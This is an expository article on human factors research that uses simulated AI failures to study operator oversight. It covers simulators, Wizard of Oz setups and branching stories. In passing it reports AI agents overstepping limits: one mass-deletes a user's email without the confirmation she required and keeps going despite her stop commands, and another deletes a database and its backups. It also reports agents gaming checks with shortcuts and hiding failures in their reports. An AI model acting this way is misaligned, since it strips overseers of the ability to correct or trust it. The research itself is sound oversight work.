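# Simulated AI failures as a way to study how human operators respond

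## What is being studied, and why use simulated failures?

Simulated failure studies are part of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers put a person in charge of an AI system or other automation, cause or imitate an error in it, and record whether the person notices and what they do next. They studied pilots and plant operators this way long before they studied people overseeing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. The results are useful to the extent that they carry over to actual work, where failures are real and people may get hurt.

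A real failure occurred in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating it and describes the events in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless vehicles from a distance. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash while the stop arms were still extended.

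The worker in Novi was the *operator*, the person responsible for monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. The prompt was an *alert*, meaning any signal from a system that asks the operator to look, decide or act, including a request for permission. The setting was *live oversight*, the supervision of a system in real use, where errors have real consequences. If researchers showed the same footage to a volunteer and asked the same question, the volunteer's answer would be an *elicited response*, which is what a person does or says in a situation that researchers have arranged. If the researchers also made the system go wrong at a moment they chose, that error would be a *staged failure*.

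A *silent failure* is an error that no alert or visible fault announces. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an example from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine tasks. The laboratory gave an agent data on fruit flies and told it to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with the light off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used only one fly. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group average, so the final numbers fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only by going back through the agent's steps. The lead researcher also described a subtler error that can occur when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The agent can attach every label to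 the wrong video frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

### Why observing real work is not enough

One reason to simulate serious failures is that they are rare, so researchers who watch operators at work would seldom see how they respond to one. By late January 2026, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, while Waymo said its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States. These figures cover different places and periods, so they can't be combined into a failure rate, but the rate is clearly low. If, for example, a failure occurred once in 2,000 encounters and an operator handled 50 encounters a day, a researcher would wait 40 working days, on average, to see that operator face it once.

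AI agents present the same difficulty. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its coding agent. Most of the agent's actions carried little risk, and only a tiny fraction were irreversible. Users also often make no decision that researchers could observe. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on the same study.

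Researchers can't responsibly cause a real failure instead of waiting for one. For example, they can't send a car past a stopped school bus to find out whether a remote worker will object.

The remaining source is records of past failures, which are incomplete. In aviation, investigators sort the causes of an accident with a standard scheme that runs from the individual's unsafe act up to the organisation's processes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contrasts this with the public databases of AI incidents, which depend on voluntary and public information and so usually lack the agent's reasoning and other sensitive details. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that the databases also rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies.

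Near misses are recorded even less reliably. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, although mature high-risk industries do so routinely. The EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" rests mainly on harm that has occurred. Under a definition like that, the Austin car, which hit nobody, would probably go unrecorded. Automatic logging does not close the gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

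Even a well-publicised AI failure can leave it unclear how the operator responded. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, was using an AI assistant called OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she tried to stop it from her phone, failed, and had to run to her computer. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), has a two-sentence, AI-generated summary that mentions the repeated attempts to stop the agent but gives no timings. A designer of stop buttons would want to know how many seconds passed before she noticed the deletions and what her phone was showing her.

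The main reason to simulate failures is that a record, however good, shows only how one operator responded to one design. Footage from that morning in Novi can't show whether the worker would have answered correctly if the prompt had read "Are the stop arms out?" or if the screen had shown a close-up of the bus.

Comparing results before and after a change helps only a little. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and reported a material improvement, yet its cars had received at least four more violations in Austin by late January. The matter is still unresolved. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Four violations are too few to separate the effect of new software from the effects of different traffic or staff. In a simulation,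 researchers can show the same bus to two hundred people, give half of them one prompt and half the other, and compare their responses.

### Monitoring and intervention

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring is the continuing observation of what the system does. Intervention is the action that follows when something looks wrong, such as correcting an output, halting the system or passing the case to someone else.

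In this account, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available to the operator, and that the operator detect it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues treat this whole process as a signal detection problem. Intervention requires capability, which covers the operator's authority, skill and willingness to act, and feasibility, which means that some available action would work in the situation.

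The wrong answer in Austin was a failure of monitoring, and it could have arisen at any of the three points. The stop arms may have been hard to see in the picture, or they may have been clear and the worker overlooked them or thought they did not apply to oncoming traffic. These causes have different remedies (a better camera feed, a better screen, better training), so a study that records only "wrong answer" gives a designer little help in choosing among them. Yue noticed the failure, understood it and wanted to stop it, but the command from her phone did not work, a problem that a test of noticing alone would have missed.

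AI agents are harder to monitor than older machines with fixed alarm thresholds, partly because they produce so much text. Passi and Singh recount a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked a simple question: of the US cities where presidents were born, which two are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it. Checking their work would have meant reading 7,230 words, about half an hour at an ordinary pace, and checking it live would have meant keeping up while the agents were still writing. Gaube and colleagues add that the signals to be monitored are often probabilities that drift over time, and that some problems show up only across many cases.

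In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) examine how AI agents affect the people who operate them. The person using an agent is usually also the person overseeing it, and has to approve one request after another. Many operators stop reading the requests closely, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Agents can also produce reports that conceal their failures, so the operator's main source of information may be unreliable.

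Intervening can also be harder. An agent's early mistake feeds into every later step, so there may be little time in which it is easy to correct. The proper repair may be to the model or its data, which the operator cannot access. And an operator who has only been clicking "approve" may have lost track of what the agent is doing, or over months may have lost the skill to take over. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the more the machine does, the less prepared the person is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues can draw on decades of research on older automation, but they describe the evidence on AI agents as still emerging, and some of it consists of users' own reports. If they are right, a one-hour experiment with fresh volunteers will miss part of the problem, because the volunteers have not had the months of routine that wear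 an operator down.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists the abilities this involves, including detecting anomalies, overriding an output and stopping the system. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. These dates come from a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

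There is no settled way to show that oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two extremes. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but a trained overseer with a stop button can still miss every error. The other extreme is to have overseers monitor a system for a set time and to record whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. This gives real evidence, but it requires specialist staff and often several studies, and findings from one workplace may not hold in another.

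### The range of methods

The table lists several ways researchers can run such a test, from least to most like real work, using the school bus as the example.

| Method | The school bus in this form | What researchers control | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Participants read about the bus and state what they would answer | Every word, the same for everyone | Actual behaviour; they get a stated intention |
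| Branching story | Participants pick an answer, and the story continues from that choice | The order of events and the options | Responses that the writer did not foresee |
| Group exercise | A remote assistance team talks through the morning as organisers feed in news | What the team learns, and when | Repeatability, since each group takes its own course |
| Working simulator | Participants answer a stream of prompts on a replica of the worker's screen, with some staged failures | The failure, its timing and the screen design | Real stakes and the long routine of the job |
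| Planted test in real work | A worker on shift receives a recorded bus scene among the genuine prompts | The planted case and its correct answer | Control over the rest of the shift, and any failure too dangerous to plant |

The order is rough, because a group exercise with a company's own staff in their own control room may be closer to the real job than a crude simulator operated by students. People who suspect a test may behave differently in any of the five, even those closest to the real job.

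### Three kinds of validity

Whether a method's results hold outside the study is a question of validity. Roberts, Stanton and three co-authors reviewed the literature on simulators and found that writers use a wide range of terms interchangeably. "Fidelity" usually means how closely a simulator resembles the real thing. Validity concerns the results, which can be misleading even when the simulator looks very realistic. There are three kinds of validity, and they are easy to confuse.

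Suppose a company is choosing between two alert designs. In the simulator, operators take an average of 2 seconds to respond to design A and 3 seconds to respond to design B. In real work, they take 4 seconds with A and 6 with B. The simulator lacks *absolute validity*, which would require it to give the same numbers as real work. It still has *relative validity*, which requires only the same direction or ranking of effects, because operators respond faster to A in both settings.

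The kind of validity a company needs depends on the decision. Relative validity is enough for choosing between A and B, because the simulator identifies the better design. It is not enough for deciding how long a car should wait for an answer before it moves off. If the company chose 3.5 seconds, the average operator would answer in time with either design in the simulator, but too late with both on the road.

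*Predictive validity* is how well a person's or group's simulated response forecasts their later real behaviour, and it can fail even when the simulator ranks designs correctly. For example, three operators using design A might respond in 1, 2 and 3 seconds in the simulator and, in the same order, 5, 3 and 4 seconds at work. The averages are still 2 and 4 seconds, as before, but the quickest person in the simulator is the slowest on the job, so a company that hired on simulator scores would have picked the wrong person. To detect this, researchers have to follow the same people from the simulator into real work, whereas a check on relative validity can use two separate groups.

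## How is an AI failure staged in a working simulator?

In a working simulator, participants operate a system that reacts to what they do. Researchers have to build that system, make it reliable enough that participants get comfortable using it, and then make it fail in the same way for everyone. They choose the failure first, because the task, the screens and the timing all depend on it.

### Where the failures come from

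Researchers can take failures from records of past incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public databases that together held 3,754 records of AI incidents in June 2026. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed AI agent had failed someone who used or encountered it, and sorted them into 12 types of failure. The table shows the three types most relevant to an operator's job. "Low autonomy" means that a person took part in each of the agent's actions, and "high autonomy" means that the agent acted alone between checks.

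| Type of failure | Incidents (of 695) | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later steps or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 | A coding agent wrote a login check that let in the people it should block, and more than 170 apps shipped with it |
| Someone sees the failure but has no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
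| Someone tries to stop the system or take over, and the attempt fails | 42 | 25 | 17 | Summer Yue's repeated stop commands did not halt OpenClaw, which deleted more than 200 emails |

The 695 incidents were all publicly reported, so 152 out of 695, or 22 percent, is not a reliable estimate of the share of agent failures that go unnoticed. The true share may well be higher, because an error that nobody ever notices cannot enter a database. One incident can also fall under several types, and Wang and colleagues count chatbots and voice assistants as agents.

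Their search also missed some incidents. They checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that roughly 230 are missing in total. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the list of failure types looks fairly complete, and a researcher can use it to choose what to stage. The counts, however, are a poor guide to how often each failure happens.

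A new system has no past incidents to study, so *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a hazard analysis that starts from the design. The analyst draws a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, marks every point where information passes between them, and asks how each exchange could go wrong. Some questions are about whether the machine gives the same answer to the same input, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, and whether the machine reports a confidence level. Others are about whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, uses it wrongly or ignores it.

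Larwood and colleagues' worked example is an invented AI tool that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers when an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. The example was inspired by an event in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. They look at the moment when the controller reads the recommendation and list what could go wrong: the order may keep changing, the controller may not understand it, or it may take too long to work out. They then follow the consequences. A controller who cannot make sense of the recommendations may start to ignore them all, or may accept one without understanding it.

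This is a paper exercise, so it gives no evidence about how controllers would respond, but each entry can be staged as a failure in a simulator. For example, researchers could reshuffle the recommended order every five seconds while one aircraft runs low on fuel. They would record whether the controller waits for the list to settle, follows whichever order is showing, or works out a new one.

### From a failure to a scenario

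Suppose researchers want to stage a failure like Yue's, with an email agent that starts deleting messages without asking.

Researchers need to give participants a task that explains why they are there and occupies their attention. Participants might spend 40 minutes answering customers' emails while the agent tidies the same inbox and deletes messages it should keep. If they only had to watch the agent, they would probably notice the deletions at once, and researchers would learn little about how people respond when they have their own work to do.

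The agent then has to succeed for a while before it fails. If it fails on its third message, participants will still be watching closely because the tool is new. If it first handles 150 messages correctly and asks permission each time, some participants will have begun to approve requests without reading them. But a simulator cannot reproduce months of routine. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

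The simplest trigger for a failure is a clock, but participants work at different speeds, so at minute 25 one may be halfway through a difficult reply and another idle. Researchers can instead tie the failure to an event, such as the 151st message, so that everyone has first seen the same amount of good work from the agent. They can also tie it to a condition, for example by making the agent fail whenever a message has an attachment.

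The simulator's interface limits how participants can respond. If the screen has only "approve" and "reject" buttons, researchers can't see who would have shut the agent down. If the agent keeps a log of deletions, they have to decide whether to keep it in view or put it behind a menu. They might give half the participants a stop button that works and the other half one that fails, as Yue's phone did, and time how long the second group takes to find another way to stop the agent.

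Each such choice increases the number of participants needed. *On the Use of Simulators to Gather Human Performance Data* (de Abreu, Maturana and Martins, 2023) points out that three factors with two settings each make eight combinations, and that a fourth makes 16. At 20 people per combination, the study would grow from 160 participants to 320.

A few people then try the scenario in a pilot to check whether participants can see the failure and whether they mistake it for a bug in the simulator. If everyone in the pilot catches the failure, or nobody does, it will be hard to show in the full study that one design works better than another.

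In the main study, researchers randomly assign participants to the different versions and give them all the same training. Afterwards, they debrief participants by explaining what was real and which failures were staged. It makes sense to first ask participants what they noticed and whether they suspected a test.

### Scripts and hidden people

The simplest way to control an AI's behaviour in a study is to replace the AI with a script of answers written in advance. Every participant then sees the same error in the same words, but the script has no answer to questions its writers did not foresee.

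In the *Wizard of Oz* method, a hidden person plays the machine. The name comes from the story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. According to *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), the hidden person may control the whole system or just one part while the rest runs by itself.

Researchers often combine the two methods. In the experiment on moral decisions in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants believed that an autonomous AI was judging the same cases as they were. The voice they heard was a set of recorded robotic messages, which a hidden assistant timed and played in an order the researchers had fixed. Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had been simulated.

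A hidden person can also imitate a machine's mistakes at chosen moments, even if the machine does not exist yet. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), a hidden operator controlled a shape-changing robotic wall, partly so that the researchers could introduce errors naturally and watch people recover from them.

*RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi and colleagues, 2026) staged failures in a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency drugs and equipment in a hospital. The robot guided 41 people to items in the cart, in a laboratory and in a hospital. It failed in its speech, its timing, its understanding of requests or its search for the item, four types of failure that the team had drawn from three years of observing such robots. Over repeated failures, participants reported less confusion and more frustration. If a study stages five failures for each person,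 the responses are therefore not comparable, because by the fifth the participant expects trouble.

The hidden person is also a source of error. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026), in *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, had five novice wizards hold 75 short conversations with 25 people through a robotic head. In one set-up, the wizard read a transcript of the person's speech and chose replies by pressing buttons. In another, the wizard could also hear the person. In a third, the wizard wore a virtual reality headset and spoke freely, and the robot's face copied the wizard's expressions. The transcript and buttons produced the longest silences. The headset produced the most natural turn-taking, but the wizards found it the most demanding.

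In a study of oversight, a participant may take one of these silences as a sign that the AI is struggling, when the wizard is only looking for the right button. If wizards pause more before the staged errors than before correct answers, participants can use the pauses to detect the errors.

One remedy is to give the wizard less to do. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), the researchers programmed every movement of the arm in advance, so the wizard only had to select the right program. They also followed published guidelines for describing their set-up, which include an entry for the wizard's mistakes, so readers can judge how consistent the simulated machine was.

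### When the plant fails and the advice is good

Many simulator studies that include an AI do not make the AI fail. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, built a control room for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Ninety-two people took part, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. Each watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then handled three plant failures that lasted 15 to 18 minutes each:

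- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank stopped working, and participants had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so participants had to regulate the pump to hold the pressure in the meantime.
- A temperature control failed, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating.

The plant had 80 alarms, which the researchers used to imitate both nuisance alarms and alarm floods, in which many alarms go off together. They divided participants equally into four groups. The first had instructions on paper and alarms that all looked alike. The second also had paper instructions, but its alarms were coloured by urgency. The third had coloured alarms and instructions on a screen, and the fourth had the same, plus an AI that suggested what to do. Each group differed from the one before in a single feature, so the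 researchers could attribute a difference in results between neighbouring groups to that feature.

The clearest difference was in how people rated the help they got in telling urgent alarms apart. In the first scenario, those without colours rated it 2.81 on average on a five-point scale, against 4.38 in the group that had colours and paper. Adding the AI made no significant difference to how people rated the alarms or the instructions. However, these ratings only measure opinions of the support, and people can like a screen that does not help them.

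*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared what people did in the same simulated plant with and without the AI. It reports 47 participants, though its group sizes add up to 48. People with the AI reacted sooner, recovered from the critical alarm faster and set the controls closer to the values in the manual. But plant outcomes were about the same in both groups, and the people without the AI had a better overall performance score. During the alarm flood, people with the AI found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the recommendations precisely.

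People with the AI also scored lower on situation awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The paper's abstract describes an increase in situation awareness, but its comparison of the two groups shows the opposite. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so the finding is not settled and needs further testing.

Losing track of the plant would matter most if the AI gave bad advice, because the operator would struggle to notice. No participant faced that situation. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as ideal, so the study shows how people handle plant failures when the AI's advice is good. To learn how people respond to bad advice, the researchers could have had the AI recommend a wrong nitrogen setting to half of the participants who used it.

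All participants met the scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest, so the drop in ratings in the last one could have come from either difficulty or tiredness. Some participants corrected the fault before the alarm sounded. Timing responses from the alarm would have produced no measurement for these participants, who did best.

### When the advice is wrong

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University varied the quality of the AI's advice in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 (Ohio State University, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with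 AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025).

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

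The fall can exceed 100 percent because the measure is how well people separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A fall of 100 percent would close that gap, and a fall of 120 percent would reverse it, so that people worried slightly more about the patients who were safe.

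The notes did little to protect people from a wrong prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. According to Ohio State University, Rayo attributes this to the solid red bar that displayed the prediction and overwhelmed everything else on the screen. If he is right, a different display might have given a different result.

The strength of this design is that it reports the effects of good and bad advice separately. If the researchers had averaged over all ten cases, the gains from good predictions would have hidden much of the harm from bad ones. Its weakness is that participants only gave a number for each case before going to the next. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient, ask a colleague or check again in ten minutes, any of which might correct a wrong first impression. The study therefore measures the judgement that comes before an intervention, but not the intervention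 itself.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) scripted both the AI's advice and its errors. Online participants played a commander in orbit around Mars. They studied six charts of a probe's proposed flight path and decided whether to land it or abort. An "AI Mission Computer" then gave its recommendation, and they made a final decision. Because the researchers recorded both decisions, they could distinguish participants who had already made the same mistake on their own from those who switched to it on the AI's advice.

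In the first phase, with 90 participants, the recommendation was always right. In the second, with another 90, it was right 60 percent of the time and failed under one weather condition, which the researchers did not disclose. Each person made ten decisions, so those in the second phase saw about four errors. Some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry, and others went straight to the charts.

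On the trials where the AI was wrong, people's final agreement with it fell towards 40 percent as they received more information about conditions, a statistically significant effect. The better-informed participants also reported more mental effort.

Srivastava and colleagues made the AI fail predictably for two reasons. Real algorithms often fail this way when given data unlike their training data. A fixed pattern of errors also lets researchers see whether people work out the AI's limits, which people could not do if the errors were random.

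A drawback of this pattern is that participants who never saw the weather data had no direct way to find the condition that caused the errors, so some of the benefit of the extra information was built into the design. Participants who received the data also heard the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct, so the weather data may not account for the whole benefit.

Four errors in ten decisions is also a very high rate, so participants can learn the pattern within one session. A remote worker whose system fails once in 2,000 prompts gets no such practice and will be surprised by most failures. Participants' responses to their first error would be more informative about that worker than their average response across all errors, but with only one response per person, the researchers would need many more participants.

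### Students as stand-ins for operators

Many simulator studies use students because they are available in large numbers and professional operators are not. Amazu and colleagues fitted their scenarios to what students could manage, and acknowledge that real operators might respond differently. Whether they would do better or worse is hard to predict. An experienced operator knows the plant better and may spot bad advice sooner, but may also have learned from years of nuisance alarms to silence alarms without looking.

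The nursing study included 12 licensed nurses, under 3 percent of the sample and too few for a useful separate estimate. Ohio State University says the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience. That adjustment helps when comparing students at different stages of training, but much less when comparing a student with a nurse who has ten years of experience.

Using students is less of a problem when a study needs only relative validity. If coloured alarms help students find the urgent one, they will probably help operators too, because both have to search the same list. The share of errors that students miss is a much less reliable guide to the share that operators would miss in a working control room.

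### Physical likeness and mental likeness

A simulator can resemble the real workplace in its equipment or in the thinking it requires. The four types that de Abreu and colleagues take from the International Atomic Energy Agency differ in which parts of the job they reproduce:

| Type | What it reproduces |
|---|---|
| Full-scope | The whole plant in detail, with a replica of the control room's consoles |
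| Compact | The plant in equal detail, with simplified controls on ordinary screens |
| Part-task | One part of the job, sometimes more accurately than a full-scope simulator |
| Basic-principle | The main principles of how the plant works, often on a desktop computer |

Full-scope simulators look most like the real thing, but they are expensive and hard to alter. De Abreu and colleagues suggest that a compact simulator with reprogrammable displays may be better for comparing screen designs.

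Reproducing the mental task can matter more than reproducing the room, because the errors that researchers want to study are mostly errors of attention and judgement. In an exact copy of the remote assistance centre in Novi, a participant who got one prompt every ten minutes, always showing a school bus, would soon know what to look for and would have plenty of time to look. A laptop on a kitchen table could instead show a steady stream of ordinary prompts, with the same camera footage and the same few seconds to answer, and one school bus after an hour. The participant would then have to do what the worker in Novi had to do, which was to pick out an unusual case from a routine.

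The Mars study falls short of this standard because it set no time limit. It can show whether people recognise bad advice when they have time to think, but not when they are in a hurry.

Physical details still matter when they change what a person has to do. A paper manual takes longer to search than a screen, and a stop button in another room takes longer to reach. Danger is harder to simulate. As de Abreu and colleagues note, people in a simulated emergency know they are not at risk, and this could change how they respond however good the equipment is.

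## How does a branching story record an operator's decisions?

A *branching story* is an interactive narrative in which the participant's choices decide what happens next. Researchers write the possible results in advance instead of having a simulator calculate them. The participant reads or watches a scene until it reaches a *decision point*, where they must make a choice, which the software records. A branching story is usually cheaper to build than a simulator because it needs no model of a chemical plant or an email system. It also records more than an ordinary written scenario, which stops after one response.

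*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) used ordinary scenarios to study how people respond to failures of AI agents. Participants read cards, each with the name of a type of failure, a definition and a short example. They then answered questions such as how easily they would notice the failure and what they would do. This is a quick way to collect opinions on several kinds of failure. But participants were told about each failure instead of having to detect it, and they never had to deal with the results of what they said they would do.

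### The story as a graph

Researchers can draw a branching story as a graph, with a box for each scene and an arrow for each transition from one scene to the next. Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Interactive Narrative Systems*, turn this picture into a formal model with five parts:

- a set of states, *S*, each of which is one complete situation in the story
- a set of transitions, *T*, made up of the participant's actions, *A*, and the system's events, *E*
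- a function, γ, that gives the next state for a state and a transition, so that γ(*s*, *t*) = *s′*
- a starting state
- a set of goal states, where the story is meant to end

The model separates actions from events because some things happen that the participant did not choose. For example, if the operator pauses an AI agent and a nurse then rings to complain, the pause is an action and the call is an event.

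Software called the experience manager uses the current state and the participant's action, if there is one, to decide which arrow to follow to the next state. If the participant does nothing, the software commonly waits for a set time and then treats the silence as a response. A study of oversight needs this feature because operators can respond to an alert by ignoring it.

Many stories also keep hidden state variables, which are running totals that the participant can't see, such as time lost or damage done. In the strict model, every combination of values is a separate state, so three variables with three levels each would turn one scene into 27 states. Twine, a free tool for writing interactive fiction, avoids this by storing the variables separately from the scenes. *Vignettes in Twine* (Freedman and colleagues, 2018) explains how to build experiments with it. In one example, participants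 go shopping with $10. The program subtracts the price of each purchase and offers only the items they can still afford.

### An invented example: the operating list

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI scheduling agent to book patients into operating theatres. At 4:10 p.m. the operator sees the alert "More changes than usual to tomorrow's list." The alert is ambiguous because a surgeon has called in sick, which would explain a lot of changes. But the agent has also mistaken two patients called Maria Silva for one person and cancelled one of their operations.

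The story tracks three hidden variables: staff time lost, the number of patients wrongly cancelled, and the wards' trust in the operator, which starts at 8 out of 10. The trust score is part of the story and does not measure how much the participant trusts the AI.

| Choice at 4:10 | What happens next | Staff time lost | Patients wrongly cancelled | Wards' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The agent carries on and makes the same mistake with another pair of namesakes | 0 minutes | 2 | 8 |
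| Query | The agent lists 14 changes: 13 marked "surgeon unavailable" and one marked "duplicate booking" | 5 minutes | 1 | 8 |
| Pause | The agent stops, and new requests from the wards pile up | 15 minutes | 1 | 7 |
| Shut down | Staff finish the list by hand | 60 minutes | 1 | 4 |

At 4:30 a nurse rings to ask why Maria Silva is not on the list. If the wards' trust has fallen below 5, the nurse complains to a colleague first and rings at 4:40 instead. The operator can tell the nurse that a surgeon is ill, put only Silva back on the list, or put her back and check the whole list for similar mistakes.

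Dana, an imaginary participant, closes the alert after two seconds. When the nurse rings, Dana puts Maria Silva back, checks the whole list and finds the second cancelled patient. Tomas queries the alert, looks at the agent's reply for 40 seconds and lets the agent continue, so it makes the second mistake in his story too. When the nurse rings, he explains that a surgeon is ill, and both patients miss their operations.

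If the researchers had asked only about the alert, Tomas would have looked more careful than Dana. His later choices show that he wanted information but did not use the clue in it. He might do better if the agent's reply separated the odd change from the 13 routine ones. Dana's quick dismissal suggests she gave the alert little thought, but she knew what to do once somebody described a specific problem. She might do better with an alert that named the cancelled patient.

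These interpretations could be wrong, because the record of Tomas's choices would be the same if he had spent the 40 seconds looking out of the window. Researchers can check by asking participants, after the story ends, what they thought the "duplicate booking" was.

### Sixty-four paths

Branching quickly produces more paths than a study can fill. A story with six decision points and two options at each has 2⁶ = 64 paths. If 320 participants split evenly, five people take each path, and one person can change a path's result by 20 percentage points. With four options at each point, the story would have 4,096 paths, far more than the number of participants.

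People rarely split evenly, which makes the problem worse. If 80 percent choose the more popular option at each of the six decisions, about 84 of the 320 people will take the most popular path. Only about one person in 15,600 would make all six unpopular choices. The amount of writing also multiplies, because a story whose branches never rejoin needs 63 decision scenes and 64 endings.

The remedy is to make the branches rejoin at decision points that every participant reaches. Clerc and colleagues call each of these points an island, a term from earlier work on training stories. With six islands, all 320 participants answer the same six questions. The writer needs only six decision scenes, 12 short scenes that each show the result of one choice, and however many endings the hidden variables require.

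Employers already use branching tests to assess job applicants. For *A theory of branched situational judgment tests and their applicant reactions*, Reddock, Auer and Landers (2020) interviewed 25 specialists about how to design them. In every branching test the specialists described, the branches rejoined somewhere, partly for fairness. If a colleague called Joe has information that participants will need later, the story has to lead everyone to Joe, whatever they chose earlier.

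In the hospital story, every branch leads to the nurse's call, where the operator makes another decision. The agent cancelled Maria Silva's operation before the alert appeared, so the nurse has a reason to call whatever the operator did at 4:10. That earlier choice still determines how many patients there are to find and how much time staff have lost. Without such lasting effects, participants would have only an illusion of choice, which Freedman and colleagues found in most earlier research with stories of this kind.

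Some choices can end a story too early. Clerc and colleagues tested their model on a version of Little Red Riding Hood in which the participant plays the hunter. The story breaks down if the hunter kills the wolf before it has eaten anyone. They simulated two repairs from earlier systems. In one, a fairy revives the wolf, and in the other, the hunter's action has no effect.

An operator who shuts down the scheduling agent creates the same difficulty for any later scene in which the agent has to be running. Researchers could write in a manager who orders a restart, or they could make the shutdown fail. The manager's order seems better, because a failed shutdown might teach participants that their choices don't count. Researchers could also end the story there, since an early shutdown may be the right response, but they would then get no later answers from the most cautious participants.

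### Comparing people who took different paths

When the branches rejoin, everyone gets the same question, but they have been through different events to reach it. When the nurse rings, for example, Tomas has already seen the words "duplicate booking" and Dana has not.

Suppose 80 percent of the participants who queried the alert later check the whole list, compared with 50 percent of those who ignored it. Careful people may be more likely both to query and to check, and may have checked the list anyway. The difference therefore does not show that querying an alert makes people better at finding errors.

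Researchers can randomize some events in the story to test how those events affect decisions. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, participants find a wallet and either keep it or take it to the police. Whatever they choose, the program randomly gives them good or bad feedback, and then they face a second decision. Among people who kept the wallet, only chance determined who got which feedback, so if the two feedback groups' second decisions differ by more than chance would produce, the feedback must be the cause.

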